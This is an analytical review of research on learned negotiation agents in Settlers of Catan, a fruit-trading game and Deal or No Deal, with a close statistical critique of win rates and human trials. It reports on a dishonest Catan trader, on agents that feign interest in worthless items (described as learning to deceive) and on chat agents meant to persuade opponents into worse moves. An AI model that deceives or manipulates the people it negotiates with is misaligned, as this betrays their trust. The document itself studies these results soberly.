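Efstathiou and Lemon also trained a dishonest trader, which could ask for cards it did not need and offer cards it did not have. It won 36.35 percent of games against players they had altered so that its requests influenced their trades. Against the unaltered supervised traders it won 35.81 percent, slightly less than the honest trader's 36.32 percent, so the result is no evidence that lying helped. Efstathiou and Lemon nonetheless took the 35.81 percent as evidence that those traders were open to manipulation.

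*Learning trade negotiation policies in strategic conversation* (Keizer, Cuayáhuitl and Lemon, 2015) describes a third learned trader, which learned to select offers by training in the full four-player game. Efstathiou and Lemon reported that their own trader's win rate of 32.66 percent was about 7 points higher, which puts this one near 26 percent. They concluded that training in the full game may be unnecessary in some cases. The 2015 deep RL agent, which also trained in the full game, won far more often than either trader.

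| Trader | What it learned | Where it trained | Wins against three rule-based players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep RL agent of 2015 | Offers and replies | Full game | 53.36% |
| Efstathiou and Lemon, no record of preferences | Offers | Two-player game, adversary accepts everything | 32.66% |
| Keizer and colleagues | Offers | Full game | About 26% |
| Efstathiou and Lemon, record of preferences | Offers | Two-player game, adversary has a random goal | 25.19% |

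### Why the gap has no single explanation

The deep RL agent and the preference-tracking trader differ in nearly every part of their design. Besides the differences in the table, the deep RL agent's network had 160 inputs, while the preference-tracking trader's state had only ten slots, five for its own cards and five for the adversary's preferences.

Efstathiou and Lemon's traders also used a different learning method, which Efstathiou (2016) identifies in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations* as SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning. SARSA learns from the next move the agent actually makes, while Q-learning uses the best next move available. The λ version also spreads each correction back over earlier moves. The deep RL agent could give two cards for one, while Efstathiou and Lemon's traders could ask for two cards in return for one but never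 give two.

A trader in the table learned only offers, in a two-player game, and still won a third of its games, so neither restriction necessarily limits a trader to an even share of wins. Training in the full game does not guarantee success either, since Keizer and colleagues' trader trained that way and apparently won little more than a quarter of its games.

The 2013 simulations suggest that making offers adds more wins than accepting them. An agent that accepted offers but never made any won 16.2 percent of its games, only a little more than the 12.7 percent won by an agent that refused all trades with other players. Ordinary players, which both made and accepted offers, won about 25 percent. This weakens the explanation that learned replies account for the difference in win rates, which is otherwise plausible because the three traders that left replies to the rules all won a third of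 their games or fewer, and the deep RL agent's extra trades came from accepting more offers. However, the simulations removed the agent's offers altogether, so they do not measure the value of making better ones.

A direct test would combine learned replies with rule-based offers. *QSettlers*, an undated student project by McAughan, Krishnakumar and colleagues, does roughly this. It uses a deep Q-network to judge incoming offers inside a JSettlers player and leaves learning to make offers for future work. The agent often finished second and seldom first. Its reward was 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 0 for last, so four equal players would average 5.25. The agent's average rose to about 6. But it trained for about 200 games, a tenth of what the 2015 agents had, and the team discarded around 35 percent of all games because of software errors. The experiment is too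 small to show what learned replies can achieve alone.

### How far better rules go

All these traders relied on hand-written rules for building, and Guhe and Lascarides showed that a few changes to those rules could raise win rates without any learning. The JSettlers player ranked its building plans in a fixed order, with cities first and development cards last. Guhe and Lascarides replaced this order with a comparison of waiting times. One player with the new rule won 29.9 percent of its games against three with the old one. Adding the penalty on development cards let a player win 29.3 percent of its games against three without it.

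Together with a better rule for placing the first settlements, these changes produced the 43 percent win rate against three original players. The separate gains imply a higher rate of about 50 percent. Under the earlier assumption that each agent has one fixed strength, the placement rule multiplies a player's strength by 1.86, the new ranking by 1.28 and the penalty by 1.24, which gives a combined strength of about 2.95 and a win rate of $2.95 / (2.95 + 3)$. The shortfall is a reason not to combine gains that researchers measured against different opponents.

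Changing the negotiating rules had much less effect. None of the changes Guhe and colleagues made in 2013 raised the win rate significantly above an even share, and the best reached 25.5 percent. The simpler of Efstathiou and Lemon's traders gained more over rule-based offers than any of those changes did, but less than Guhe and Lascarides gained by improving how the player built.

The same experiments show how a flawed baseline can make a new method look better than it is. The "smart" planner, which looks far ahead, won 33.8 percent of games against three players that used the fixed order, with about 30 times the computation. But it did badly against players with a small repair that made them compare waiting times instead.

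### Trading fruit with one, two or three others

Win rates in Catan depend on dice and building as well as trading. Hiraoka and colleagues studied trading alone, in a game where a learner swaps apples, oranges and grapes with one to three other traders. Each trader likes one kind of fruit, hates another and is neutral about the third. At the end of the game, a trader scores 100 points for each piece it likes, loses 100 for each piece it hates, and gets 500 more for a "fruit salad" of at least one of each kind. Traders know what the others hold but not what they like.

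The learner always starts with three pieces, likes grapes and hates oranges. Every trade swaps one piece for one, so it also finishes with three. Its best hand is the salad, which scores $100 + 0 - 100 + 500 = 500$, compared with 300 for three grapes. A good policy therefore has to acquire a hated orange, and sometimes has to make a trade that lowers its score first.

Hiraoka and colleagues compared two rewards. The end-of-dialogue reward is the final score, and every earlier turn earns nothing. The incremental reward pays for each change as it happens:

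$$r_i = \gamma\, o(i) - o(i-1)$$

Here $o(i)$ is the value of the learner's hand after turn $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 1. Suppose the learner starts with three grapes, worth 300. It swaps one for an apple, which lowers the hand's value to 200 and earns a reward of −100. It then swaps another grape for an orange, completes the salad and earns +300. The rewards add up to 200, the final score minus the starting one. Since the learner cannot change its starting hand, the incremental reward and a reward based on the final score lead to the same best policy, but the incremental reward arrives right after the trade that caused it.

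The team paired each reward with three learning algorithms:

- **Linear Q-learning** estimates the value of a move as a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as how many oranges the learner holds, and adjusts the weights after every move.
- **Least-squares policy iteration** uses the same kind of sum but refits the weights to a whole batch of dialogues at a time.
- **Neural fitted Q iteration** also learns in batches, with a neural network in place of the sum.

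A weighted sum fits this game poorly because an orange has value only if the learner can also get an apple and a grape. A neural network can represent such combinations.

The strong baselines were two planners. Both drew up the same sequences of trades, but one picked the sequence with the highest expected value and the other picked one at random. Hiraoka and colleagues ran 20,000 test dialogues per setting, against planners, random traders and mixtures of the two.

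With one other trader, the random-choice planner scored best. The neural learner with the incremental reward almost tied with it and beat the planner that chose the highest expected value. With two or three others, the learner beat both planners. The remaining five learned policies scored much worse than the planners and fell further behind the successful learner as more of the other traders acted at random. Hiraoka and colleagues concluded that learning to negotiate well is very hard even in a simple game.

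Surprisingly, choosing a plan at random beat choosing the best one. The explanation may be the same as for Efstathiou and Lemon's learner without a record. The planner keeps its 50 percent estimate whatever the other trader has already rejected, so its best plan stays the same after a rejection, and with only one partner it has nobody else to ask. The random planner tries something different. If so, part of the learner's lead over the planner that picks the best plan comes from a defect that a few more lines of rules could fix.

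### Catan agents since 2017

Most later work on Catan has addressed the whole game, and much of it has left out trading between players. An exception is *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Strategic Board Game Environments* (2019), in which Xenou, Chalkiadakis and Afantenos replaced only the trading decisions of a JSettlers player. Their network has a separate memory component for each action and learns while it plays, without prior training.

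Gendre and Kaneko (2020), in *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network*, trained an agent to handle every part of the game except trades with the other player. The *Deep Catan* agent (2022) uses tree search to simulate many continuations of a game before it chooses a move. In *Agents of Change* (2025), Belle, Barnes and colleagues had language models play Catan and write programs that play it.

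| Agent | Opponent it beat | Win rate | Even share | Trading between players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Strategic Board Game Environments* | Three JSettlers players | 52% | 25% | Yes |
| Gendre and Kaneko | One JSettlers player | 56.5% | 50% | No |
| *Deep Catan* | Its own earlier version, two players each | 58% | 50% | No |
| Belle and colleagues, October 2025 version | One AlphaBeta bot | 54% | 50% | Not reported |

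Gendre and Kaneko report a 52 percent win rate for the 2019 agent, which is the closest thing to a confirmation of the 2015 result. The 2019 agent used a different network and training method, and it also won about half its games against three JSettlers players when it controlled only the trading. This test has the same limits as the earlier one, because the opponents were again older programs of a single type.

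Gendre and Kaneko's agent won 56.5 percent of its two-player games against JSettlers, or 1.3 wins for every loss. This win rate is higher than the 2015 agent's but represents a smaller advantage, because the 2015 agent won more than three times as often as each of its opponents. Gendre and Kaneko's test was stricter in one respect, since their agent trained against past versions of itself and met JSettlers only in evaluation. They also trained an agent against one fixed, strong copy of their own program, but it adapted too closely to that copy and played poorly against JSettlers.

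Driss and Cazenave's *Deep Catan* agent won 231 of 400 games against its earlier version, and a related program that used a network to guide its search won 240 of 400 against plain tree search. Both margins are too large to be luck, but they only measure progress within one line of programs. Driss and Cazenave never tested *Deep Catan* against JSettlers, and they name trading as the next step.

Belle and colleagues tested language models against AlphaBeta, the strongest hand-written bot in the open-source simulator Catanatron. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Mistral Large each lost all ten games when they chose moves directly. A system that rewrote its own instructions over ten rounds raised Claude 3.7's average score from 3.7 points to 7.2 but won only one game in ten. In the later version of the study, a system called HexMachina instead wrote code for a player, which won 54 percent of its games.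 It takes roughly 600 games to distinguish 54 percent from 50 percent at two standard errors. The study measured points, buildings and cards, so its results don't show whether the models can negotiate.

Piszczek (2025), in *Improving Settlers of Catan agents with Natural Language*, entered agents in ranked online games against people and let some agents use the game chat to try to persuade opponents into worse moves. The agents with and without chat performed similarly. The best agent chose its moves assuming that its opponents would make a mistake.

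Hand-written rules did better in a recent test outside Catan. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) built a game of auctions, bluffs and hidden trade offers and ran 242 games among seven inexpensive language models and three rule-based programs. Two of the rule-based programs outperformed most of the language models. The language models overbid, raised their own bids and started trade challenges when they had no money left.

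## Settlers of Catan against human players

The rule-based opponents in the 2015 simulations accepted nearly all of one another's offers, and people are much harder to trade with. In 2017 Keizer, Cuayáhuitl, Guhe, Lemon and colleagues tested the deep RL trader against people who negotiated by typing into a chat window. People won 2 of their 11 games against it, a smaller share than they won against any of the study's four other programs. The team concluded that the deep RL strategy "outperforms human players", but 11 games are far too few to support that.

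### Five programs, three copies at a time

Each participant played one game against three copies of the same program. Each program had one part that played the board, for example deciding where to build and whom to rob, and another that handled trades. Four of the five programs used the improved board play of Guhe and Lascarides and differed only in how they negotiated. The fifth kept the original JSettlers board play.

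Two of the negotiators used hand-written rules. One filtered and ranked trades with the original JSettlers rules. The other could also attach an argument to an offer, for instance that the wheat would let the other player build a settlement at once. The supervised negotiator ranked legal trades with a random forest trained on human games, as in 2015. The deep RL negotiator was the version of the 2015 network trained against supervised opponents. It had won 41.58 percent of its simulated games against them. A different version had reached 53 percent against rule-based players.

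In the 2017 study, every deep RL game had one human playing against three copies of the trading agent, a setup the 2015 study did not test. The 2017 study also reports the human's win rate instead of the agent's, so a lower figure means the agent did better.

### How 212 games became 62

Keizer and colleagues advertised for players through university mailing lists, Twitter, Catan forums, and posters at the university and in a local board gaming pub. They asked for people who had played Catan at least three times, because they expected novices' results to be too noisy to show differences between the programs. Each participant received a £10 voucher and a chance to win one of two £50 prizes.

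Participants downloaded a game client that showed the board, the four players' details and a chat panel. They first played a short training game, which ended when they reached three points, and then a full game. They could type offers in ordinary English, and once the chat produced an agreement, the client displayed the trade and asked them to confirm it. This was harder for the programs than the 2015 simulations, which had used codes such as S4C. The study includes no figures on how often the programs misunderstood what people typed.

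The software randomly assigned each person one of five programs, because playing all five would have taken about four hours and people would have improved along the way. To avoid the same practice effect, the team counted only each person's first full game. After 16 weeks they had 212 games, including the training games. Only 73 were first full games, and the team dropped 11 of those because the person never negotiated, leaving 62.

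Dropping those 11 games makes sense in a study of negotiation, but it selects games by something that happened during play, which the opponent may have influenced. Keizer and colleagues do not report who won them or which programs were involved. Agents that refuse to trade with other players do badly in simulations, so the 11 people probably did worse than average, and leaving them out may have raised the human win rate. It could also have lowered it. If two of the 11 had beaten the deep RL program, the human record against it would be 4 wins in 13, or 31 percent.

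### The results

The percentages and average points below come from the paper, and the number of wins follows from them.

| Board play | Negotiator | Games | Human wins | Human win rate | Average human points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persuasion | 10 | 7 | 70.0% | 7.8 |
| Improved | Original rules | 17 | 5 | 29.4% | 8.4 |
| Improved | Persuasion | 15 | 4 | 26.7% | 7.5 |
| Improved | Deep RL | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 6.5 |
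| Improved | Supervised | 9 | 4 | 44.4% | 8.7 |

The paper gives an overall human win rate of 37.7 percent, which is the unweighted average of the five percentages. People won 22 of the 62 games, or 35.5 percent. Against the four programs with improved board play, they won 15 of 52, or 28.8 percent, close to the even share of 25 percent.

### Two wins in eleven

Humans won 18.2 percent of the games, and the three deep RL players won the other 81.8 percent, or about 27.3 percent each. Taken at face value, each copy of the agent won one and a half times as often as the person, a much smaller advantage than the threefold one over rule-based players in 2015.

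If all four players were equally good, a person would win each game with probability 0.25 and could expect 2.75 wins in 11 games. The probability of winning two or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{11}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{11-k} = 0.042 + 0.155 + 0.258 \approx 0.46$$

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two human wins. So even if the program were no better than the people, nearly half of such experiments would produce a result at least this good for deep RL. One more human win would have raised the human win rate to 27.3 percent, above an even share.

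Eleven games could hardly have shown an advantage for the program, however well it played. Even if people had lost every game, the probability of that result among equal players would have been 4.2 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. The exact 95 percent interval for the human win rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent, so it is also possible that people beat the program far more often than an equal player would.

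Keizer and colleagues rightly cautioned that their data were "too small to make any strong claims" about the programs' relative strength, and said that they were collecting more. Yet the same paper states that the deep RL program beats human players on average, and its conclusion goes beyond the data by comparing the result with those of AI systems for Go and Atari games.

They also suggested that even experienced people cannot keep track of enough of the game to find the best trades. That may be true, but another possible explanation is that three copies of a program that accepts offers as freely as the 2015 agents did traded with one another while the person was typing. If so, the person's three opponents were helping each other, however well they bargained with people. Counts of trades between programs and with the person would have distinguished these explanations, but the paper reports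 only wins and points.

Three games is also a low threshold for calling a player "experienced." In a later study of Catan players, *Persuasion with Limited Sight*, Lascarides and Guhe (2018) counted anyone with fewer than 15 games as a novice. Novices accepted plain trade offers about 31 percent of the time, and experts about 14 percent. A trader that profits from other people's willingness to trade could therefore do well against novices and poorly against experts.

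### Deep RL against the other negotiators

The comparison with the supervised program looks better for deep RL. People won 2 of 11 games (18.2 percent) against the deep RL agent and 4 of 9 (44.4 percent) against the supervised one. Keizer and colleagues wrote that this confirmed the simulated result.

Fisher's exact test suits such small counts. With the totals fixed at 20 games and 6 human wins, it gives the probability that chance alone would divide the wins at least this unevenly if the opponent made no difference. That probability is about 0.34, or one in three. If people's true win rate were 30 percent against both programs, they would be expected to win 3.3 games against deep RL and 2.7 against the supervised program, and both observed counts are within about one and a half wins of those numbers.

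The human games are also consistent with the deep RL trader keeping its full 2015 advantage. On the earlier assumption that each type of player has one fixed strength, its 41.58 percent win rate in simulation makes it about 2.1 times as strong as the supervised trader. People who win 44.4 percent of games against three supervised players should then win about 27 percent against three deep RL players, or 3 games in 11, and they won 2. But 20 games are too few to distinguish a doubling of strength from no difference.

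The evidence is weaker still for the comparison with the original rules, the rule-based baseline. People won 5 of 17 games (29.4 percent) against that program, and the same test gives a probability of about 0.67. They won 26.7 percent of games against the persuasion agent, a difference of less than half a game. Keizer and colleagues nonetheless counted both persuasion and deep RL as improvements on the two baselines.

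Average points give more information per game than win rates because they reflect the margin. People averaged 6.5 points against the deep RL agent, 8.4 against the original rule-based agent and 8.7 against the supervised agent. This is the study's best evidence for deep RL, and it agrees with the win rates. But the paper includes no significance test for the differences, and the points come from the same small set of games as the win rates, so a few lopsided games could account for much of the gap.

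### Better building made a larger difference

The two programs that used persuasion negotiated in the same way, so the difference between their results measures board play. People won 7 of 10 games against the program with the original board play and 4 of 15 against the one with improved board play (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.05). Of the five results, only the 7 wins in 10 clearly differ from an even share, since an equal player would win seven or more games out of ten about 4 times in 1,000.

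The improved player had won 43 percent of simulated games against three original players, so the team had reason to expect this result, and the borderline probability deserves more trust than it would on its own. Guhe and Lascarides had also found that the improved player built more like people than their other versions did, with 12.3 pieces per game compared with 12.9 in human games.

The size of the effect is less certain. The 43 percent win rate in simulation implies that the improved player is about 2.3 times as strong as the original, so people who win 26.7 percent of games against improved players should win about 45 percent against original ones. At that rate, they would win at least seven of ten games about 10 percent of the time. The improved player did better in both the simulations and the human games, but the 43-point gap between people's win rates against the two programs probably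 overstates its advantage.

The published average of 7.8 points for this group also looks odd. Over ten games it makes 78 points, and the seven wins account for at least 70 of them, so the three people who lost had at most 8 points between them. Since everyone starts with 2, either those three had built almost nothing by the end, as might happen if they had given up, or one of the two published figures is wrong.

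Board play would matter this much if, as Keizer and colleagues say, trading is only a small part of winning at Catan. A claim to outperform people based on the 2015 win rate therefore depends heavily on code that training did not change. With the original board play, the same network might well have lost to most of its human opponents, though nobody tested that combination.

### How many games it would take

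Suppose that people's true win rate against three deep RL players really is 18 percent. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, gives a formula for the number of games needed to tell that rate from 25 percent:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} + 0.84\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82}}{0.25 - 0.18}\right)^2 \approx 280$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A small-sample correction that NIST recommends raises the number needed to about 295, compared with the 11 in the study.

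At the rate of 62 usable games in 16 weeks, collecting 280 games against the deep RL program would have taken about a year and four months if every volunteer had played it. With volunteers spread over five programs, as they were, it would have taken nearly eight years. The vouchers would have cost only about £3,000, so the obstacle was finding volunteers.

Comparing two programs by their results against human players takes more games because both win rates are uncertain. The standard formula for two proportions gives about 48 games per program to confirm a gap as large as 18 versus 44 percent, and about 225 per program to confirm the gap between deep RL and the original rules, 18 versus 29 percent.

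Lascarides and Guhe, who had both worked on the 2017 study, later wrote that testing a single factor's effect on the Catan win rate takes about 10,000 games, and that collecting that many from people is unfeasible. A sample that large is suited to detecting differences of one or two percentage points. A few hundred games would be enough to test the larger differences that the 2017 results suggest, and an academic team could collect that many, though with considerable effort.

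Lascarides and Guhe instead measured something that happens more often than a win. They showed 49 people positions from Catan games, asked what each person wanted to build next, and then offered a trade that would take away cards the person needed to build it. About half the offers came with a remark about what the trade would make possible. Lascarides and Guhe report that such remarks raised the acceptance rate from 21.9 to 33.2 percent, but their totals count the offers with remarks about building, and the matching plain offers, two or three times. Counting each of the 1,413 offers once gives a rise from 24.2 to 39.3 percent. Either way, persuasion clearly affected people's choices, an effect that had not been clear in 32 complete games. The experiment did not measure whether persuasion helps anyone win.

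### Later games between one person and three programs

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same format with more games. Forty people played 82 games of a simplified version of the conquest game Risk, with one person facing three language models in each game. Players could negotiate privately and break their promises. People won 41.5 percent of the games, with a standard error of about 5 points, which is well above an even share of 25 percent.

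O'Neill and colleagues also had language models play from the same 82 starting positions as the people. This control was missing in 2017, when no program took the human's seat against three deep RL traders. An average model won 22.0 percent from those positions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six models, won 44.6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from the human result. So the people were far better than a typical model and about as good as a top one, which the human win rate alone could not have shown. The sample was larger partly because some people played up to six games, so they could learn as they went, and the 82 results are not fully independent.

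Other recent work scores bargaining by the value of the deals. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people trading chips for real incentives captured 59 percent of the available surplus, and language models captured 62 percent. *PieArena* (Zhu and Cui, 2026) found that a leading language model matched or exceeded trained business students in negotiations adapted from MBA courses. A deal's value can vary by degrees, so each negotiation gives more information than a win or loss in a four-player game with dice.

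## Dividing items by chat: Deal or No Deal

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few objects between them. Unlike Catan scores, which also reflect dice and building, their points depend entirely on what they say to each other and whether they agree. Lewis and colleagues introduced the game in 2017 and trained agents to play it in ordinary English. Their reward-trained agent easily outscored an imitation-trained one when they played each other, but it scored lower than the imitation-trained agent when each played against people.

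### The game and the human records

Both players see the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the objects, which total 10 points. Every kind of object is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players can't both score 10. They chat until one of them marks a deal, then each separately enters the split. After ten turns they may end without a deal, in which case both score zero.

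In one of the paper's examples, an agent and a person divide a book, a hat and three balls. The book is worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. To the person, the book is worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The person first proposed to keep only the book, which would have given them 3 points and the agent 4. They settled on the three balls for the person, worth 6 points, and the book and hat for the agent, worth 10. Unlike the first proposal, this deal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side could gain without the other losing.

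To get training data, Lewis and colleagues recorded 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, and 80.1 percent ended in agreement. Workers earned $0.15 per dialogue and $0.05 more for a perfect 10, so someone who settled for 4 points earned as much as someone who held out for 9. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, criticised this scheme because it rewards finishing quickly, and paid $0.20 per point instead. The original scheme matters for the later results because all the 2017 agents began by copying these dialogues.

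### Imitation, reward and rollouts

The imitation model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time. It is given one player's values and learns to predict each next word of the dialogue. Another part of the network reads the finished dialogue and predicts how the items are split. Because the model learns to predict both sides' words, it can also play the partner in a simulated conversation. Lewis and colleagues found that it wrote fluent English but was "overly willing to compromise".

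For reinforcement learning, one copy of this model negotiated with a frozen copy and adjusted its weights after each dialogue, using the credit

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

for each word $x_t$ it had written. Here $r$ is its score in the dialogue, $\mu$ the running average score, $T$ the length of the dialogue and $t$ the position of the word. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a word ten places before the end gets about 60 percent of the credit or blame that the last word gets. After every four such updates the learner made one supervised update on the human records, to keep its language close to English. Training took 4,086 simulated dialogues, about a hundredth of what Hiraoka and colleagues used for their fruit traders.

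Rollouts involve no further training. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates and simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, writing both sides' words. It sends the candidate with the best average score. Suppose the partner has offered a split worth 5 points. Accepting gives 5 in every simulation. A counteroffer might lead to scores of 8, 8, 0, 8 and 5, an average of 5.8, so the agent makes the counteroffer. The real calculation also scales each score by how probable the model finds that split, because both sides earn nothing if they report different splits. Without rollouts, an imitation model tends to accept, because there are only a few ways to say yes and many ways to make a counteroffer, so each wording of a counteroffer is less probable.

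Both methods depend on the imitation model as a stand-in for a human partner. Reinforcement learning uses it as the opponent, and rollouts use it, or the version of it further trained on reward, to predict what the partner will say next.

### Both halves of the table

Lewis and colleagues tested the imitation model and the reinforcement learning (RL) agent, each with and without rollouts. All four systems negotiated over held-out scenarios, first with the imitation model and then with people on Mechanical Turk, who were told that their partner was human. The tables list the agent's points first and its partner's second.

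| Against the imitation model | Score over all dialogues | Score over agreed deals | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 6.2 | 87.9% |
| RL | 7.1 to 4.2 | 7.9 to 4.7 | 89.9% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 7.9 to 5.5 | 92.9% |
| RL with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 8.8 to 4.5 | 94.4% |

The first row is the control that some of the Catan studies lacked. Two imitation models split the points evenly, so the RL agent's 7.1 to 4.2 result is a real advantage over this opponent. The RL agent also reached agreement slightly more often.

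| Against people | Score over all dialogues | Score over agreed deals | Agreement rate | Rate × agent's agreed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% | 4.74 |
| RL | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% | 4.31 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% | 5.12 |
| RL with rollouts | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% | 4.58 |

The last column isn't in the paper. It multiplies the agreement rate by the agent's score over agreed deals, which should give the score over all dialogues because failed ones earn nothing. The products match the published scores for all four systems, allowing for rounding. (The 5.12 appears as 5.2, which is possible if the agreed score was nearer 7.15 than 7.10.)

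By the same product of agreement rate and points per deal, the RL agent scored 0.44 points less per dialogue than the imitation agent when negotiating with people. It earned 0.2 points more per deal, which added about 0.14 points per dialogue at these agreement rates. But its agreement rate was 9.2 percentage points lower, which, at about 6.3 points per deal, reduced its score by 0.58. To match imitation at 6.4 points per deal, it would have needed an agreement rate of about 74 percent.

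The imitation model with rollouts and no reinforcement learning had the best score per dialogue with people, 5.2. Adding reinforcement learning raised its points per deal from 7.1 to 8.0 but lowered its agreement rate by 15 percentage points, so its score per dialogue fell to 4.6.

That combined system is the only one of the four that outscored its human partners, as Lewis and colleagues point out. But it earned slightly less than plain imitation, which lost to its partners by more than a point. The combined system came out ahead because its partners averaged only 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for the imitation model's partners. (Even 4.2 looks a little high, as 57.2 percent of 7.1 is 4.1.) The imitation model is slightly better for a player who wants points for themselves, and also better for the person negotiating with it.

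### Did reinforcement learning beat imitation with people?

"Deal or No Deal" claims to be the first to show that agents trained by reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". In the table, agents trained by reinforcement learning score higher than supervised agents over agreed deals, by 0.2 points without rollouts and 0.9 with them. Over all dialogues they score lower, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. The claim is therefore true only if failed negotiations are excluded, but the rules of the game count them as zero. The results section makes a weaker claim, that "goal-based" methods beat imitation in negotiations with people, which holds only for rollouts used alone.

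The lead over agreed deals is also less clean than it looks. Deals that close are not a random sample of negotiations. An agent that demands a lot will close mainly where the partner happens to want different things, and those are the scenarios in which both sides can score well. There is a sign of this in the numbers. Liao and colleagues calculated that if players always chose the split with the largest total, the two sides together would average about 15 points. The combined system and its human partners averaged 15.1 together over their agreed deals, although about one deal in six was not even Pareto-optimal. The likeliest explanation is that the hard scenarios had dropped out. (The test scenarios might also have been somewhat easier than average.)

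The 0.4-point deficit may be due to chance. The published table gives neither standard errors nor the number of dialogues with people. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained an agent by much the same method and measured its score over about 100 talks with people, with a standard error of 0.39 points. With that much spread, each system would need roughly 700 talks before a gap of 0.4 reached two standard errors. Reinforcement learning may therefore have done no harm overall, but there is no evidence that it helped with people, and the drop in agreement from 76.5 to 67.3 percent suggests that it hurt.

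### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues' explanation is that people would often rather take nothing than give in to a partner who does not compromise. Their goal-based agents tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly. The combined system's dialogues with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 for the imitation model. Repetition worked against the imitation model because it had learned from people who mostly agreed in the end, so the agents had never met a partner who punished repetition.

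In an example from Chawla and colleagues, the agents were dividing two books, a hat and three balls, and the imitation model valued each book at 0, the hat at 7 and each ball at 1. The RL agent asked for the hat and the balls, and the imitation model answered "deal" and scored zero. An agent trained against such a partner does not need to learn when to concede, and Chawla and colleagues call the whole procedure "fundamentally flawed".

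The workers' pay may have made it easier to refuse deals. If they earned the same flat fee as those who supplied the data, they lost no money by turning down a 6-point deal and only had to keep negotiating until the tenth turn. People with something at stake might have been more patient with a stubborn agent. The agreement rate also drops when the two sides enter conflicting splits, and the paper does not separate those failures from walk-aways. The combined system could have caused both by sometimes opening a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counteroffer, which partners found frustrating. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came at the end and rarely led to more haggling, so the agent may have learned that they help get an offer accepted.

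The finding discussed most in the paper is that agents feigned interest in items they didn't value. In one dialogue, an agent and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats had any value to the agent, at 5 points each. The agent began by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and gave up the books as if that were a concession. It scored 10 and the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

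They found "numerous cases" of this but did not count them or compare the rate with the imitation model's. Demanding nearly everything at first and then retreating is also ordinary haggling, which the agent could have learned from the human records without representing the books as worthless. The behaviour does occur and benefits the agent, but these dialogues can't settle whether it involves anything like an intention to mislead.

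### Attempts to repair the training

The most direct follow-up, *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), came within months. It separated what a message means from how it is worded, so that learning from reward could change the agent's decisions without making its English worse. Yarats and Lewis reported higher scores and no drift away from human language. This addresses the language problem, but not the problem of a partner that gives in too easily.

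*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) focused on improving the partner that the learner negotiates with. The agents exchanged five coded moves, such as propose, insist and agree, an approach taken from a 2018 study that reused the game. Whenever the learner made a move to which the partner model assigned a low probability, an "expert" finished the dialogue in the partner's place, and the partner then trained on the expert's replies. The expert, which stood in for a person, was a model trained to imitate the full set of human dialogues. Over time the partner learned to reject repeated demands.

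They then had 101 people negotiate with every agent. Plain reinforcement learning produced agents that badgered their partners and closed fewer deals. Mixing in supervised updates, as Lewis and colleagues had done, made agents compromise too much, because each supervised update pulled them back towards the records. The agent trained with the improving partner scored better relative to its human partners than the mixed agent did, and closed more deals than the plain one. On average, every agent finished behind its human partners, and so did the expert. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people bargain harder than the 2017 records suggest, which fits the complaint about the pay.

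Chawla and colleagues kept free text and the 2017 code and trained six agents, varying the reward and the partner. The reward was either the agent's own points or a "fair" version,

$$U = x_{\text{own}} - 0.75\,\lvert x_{\text{own}} - x_{\text{partner}} \rvert,$$

under which an 8 to 4 split is worth 5 and a 6 to 6 split is worth 6. The partner was the imitation model or one of two frozen RL agents, one selfish and one fair. A dialogue that reached 20 messages without a deal scored zero, so an agent facing a stubborn partner could learn what stubbornness costs. Each agent then held about 100 talks with people.

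| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Human partner's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation model (the 2017 recipe) | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Selfish RL agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Own points | Fair RL agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Selfish RL agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair RL agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |

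Training against a selfish partner halved the failures to reach a deal and raised the human partners' scores by about a point and a half. The agent itself earned less per deal than under the 2017 recipe (6.54 points compared with 6.96), but it closed enough extra deals to score slightly higher overall. The differences among the agents' own scores were not significant, so the study's main evidence for the second agent is its partners' gains.

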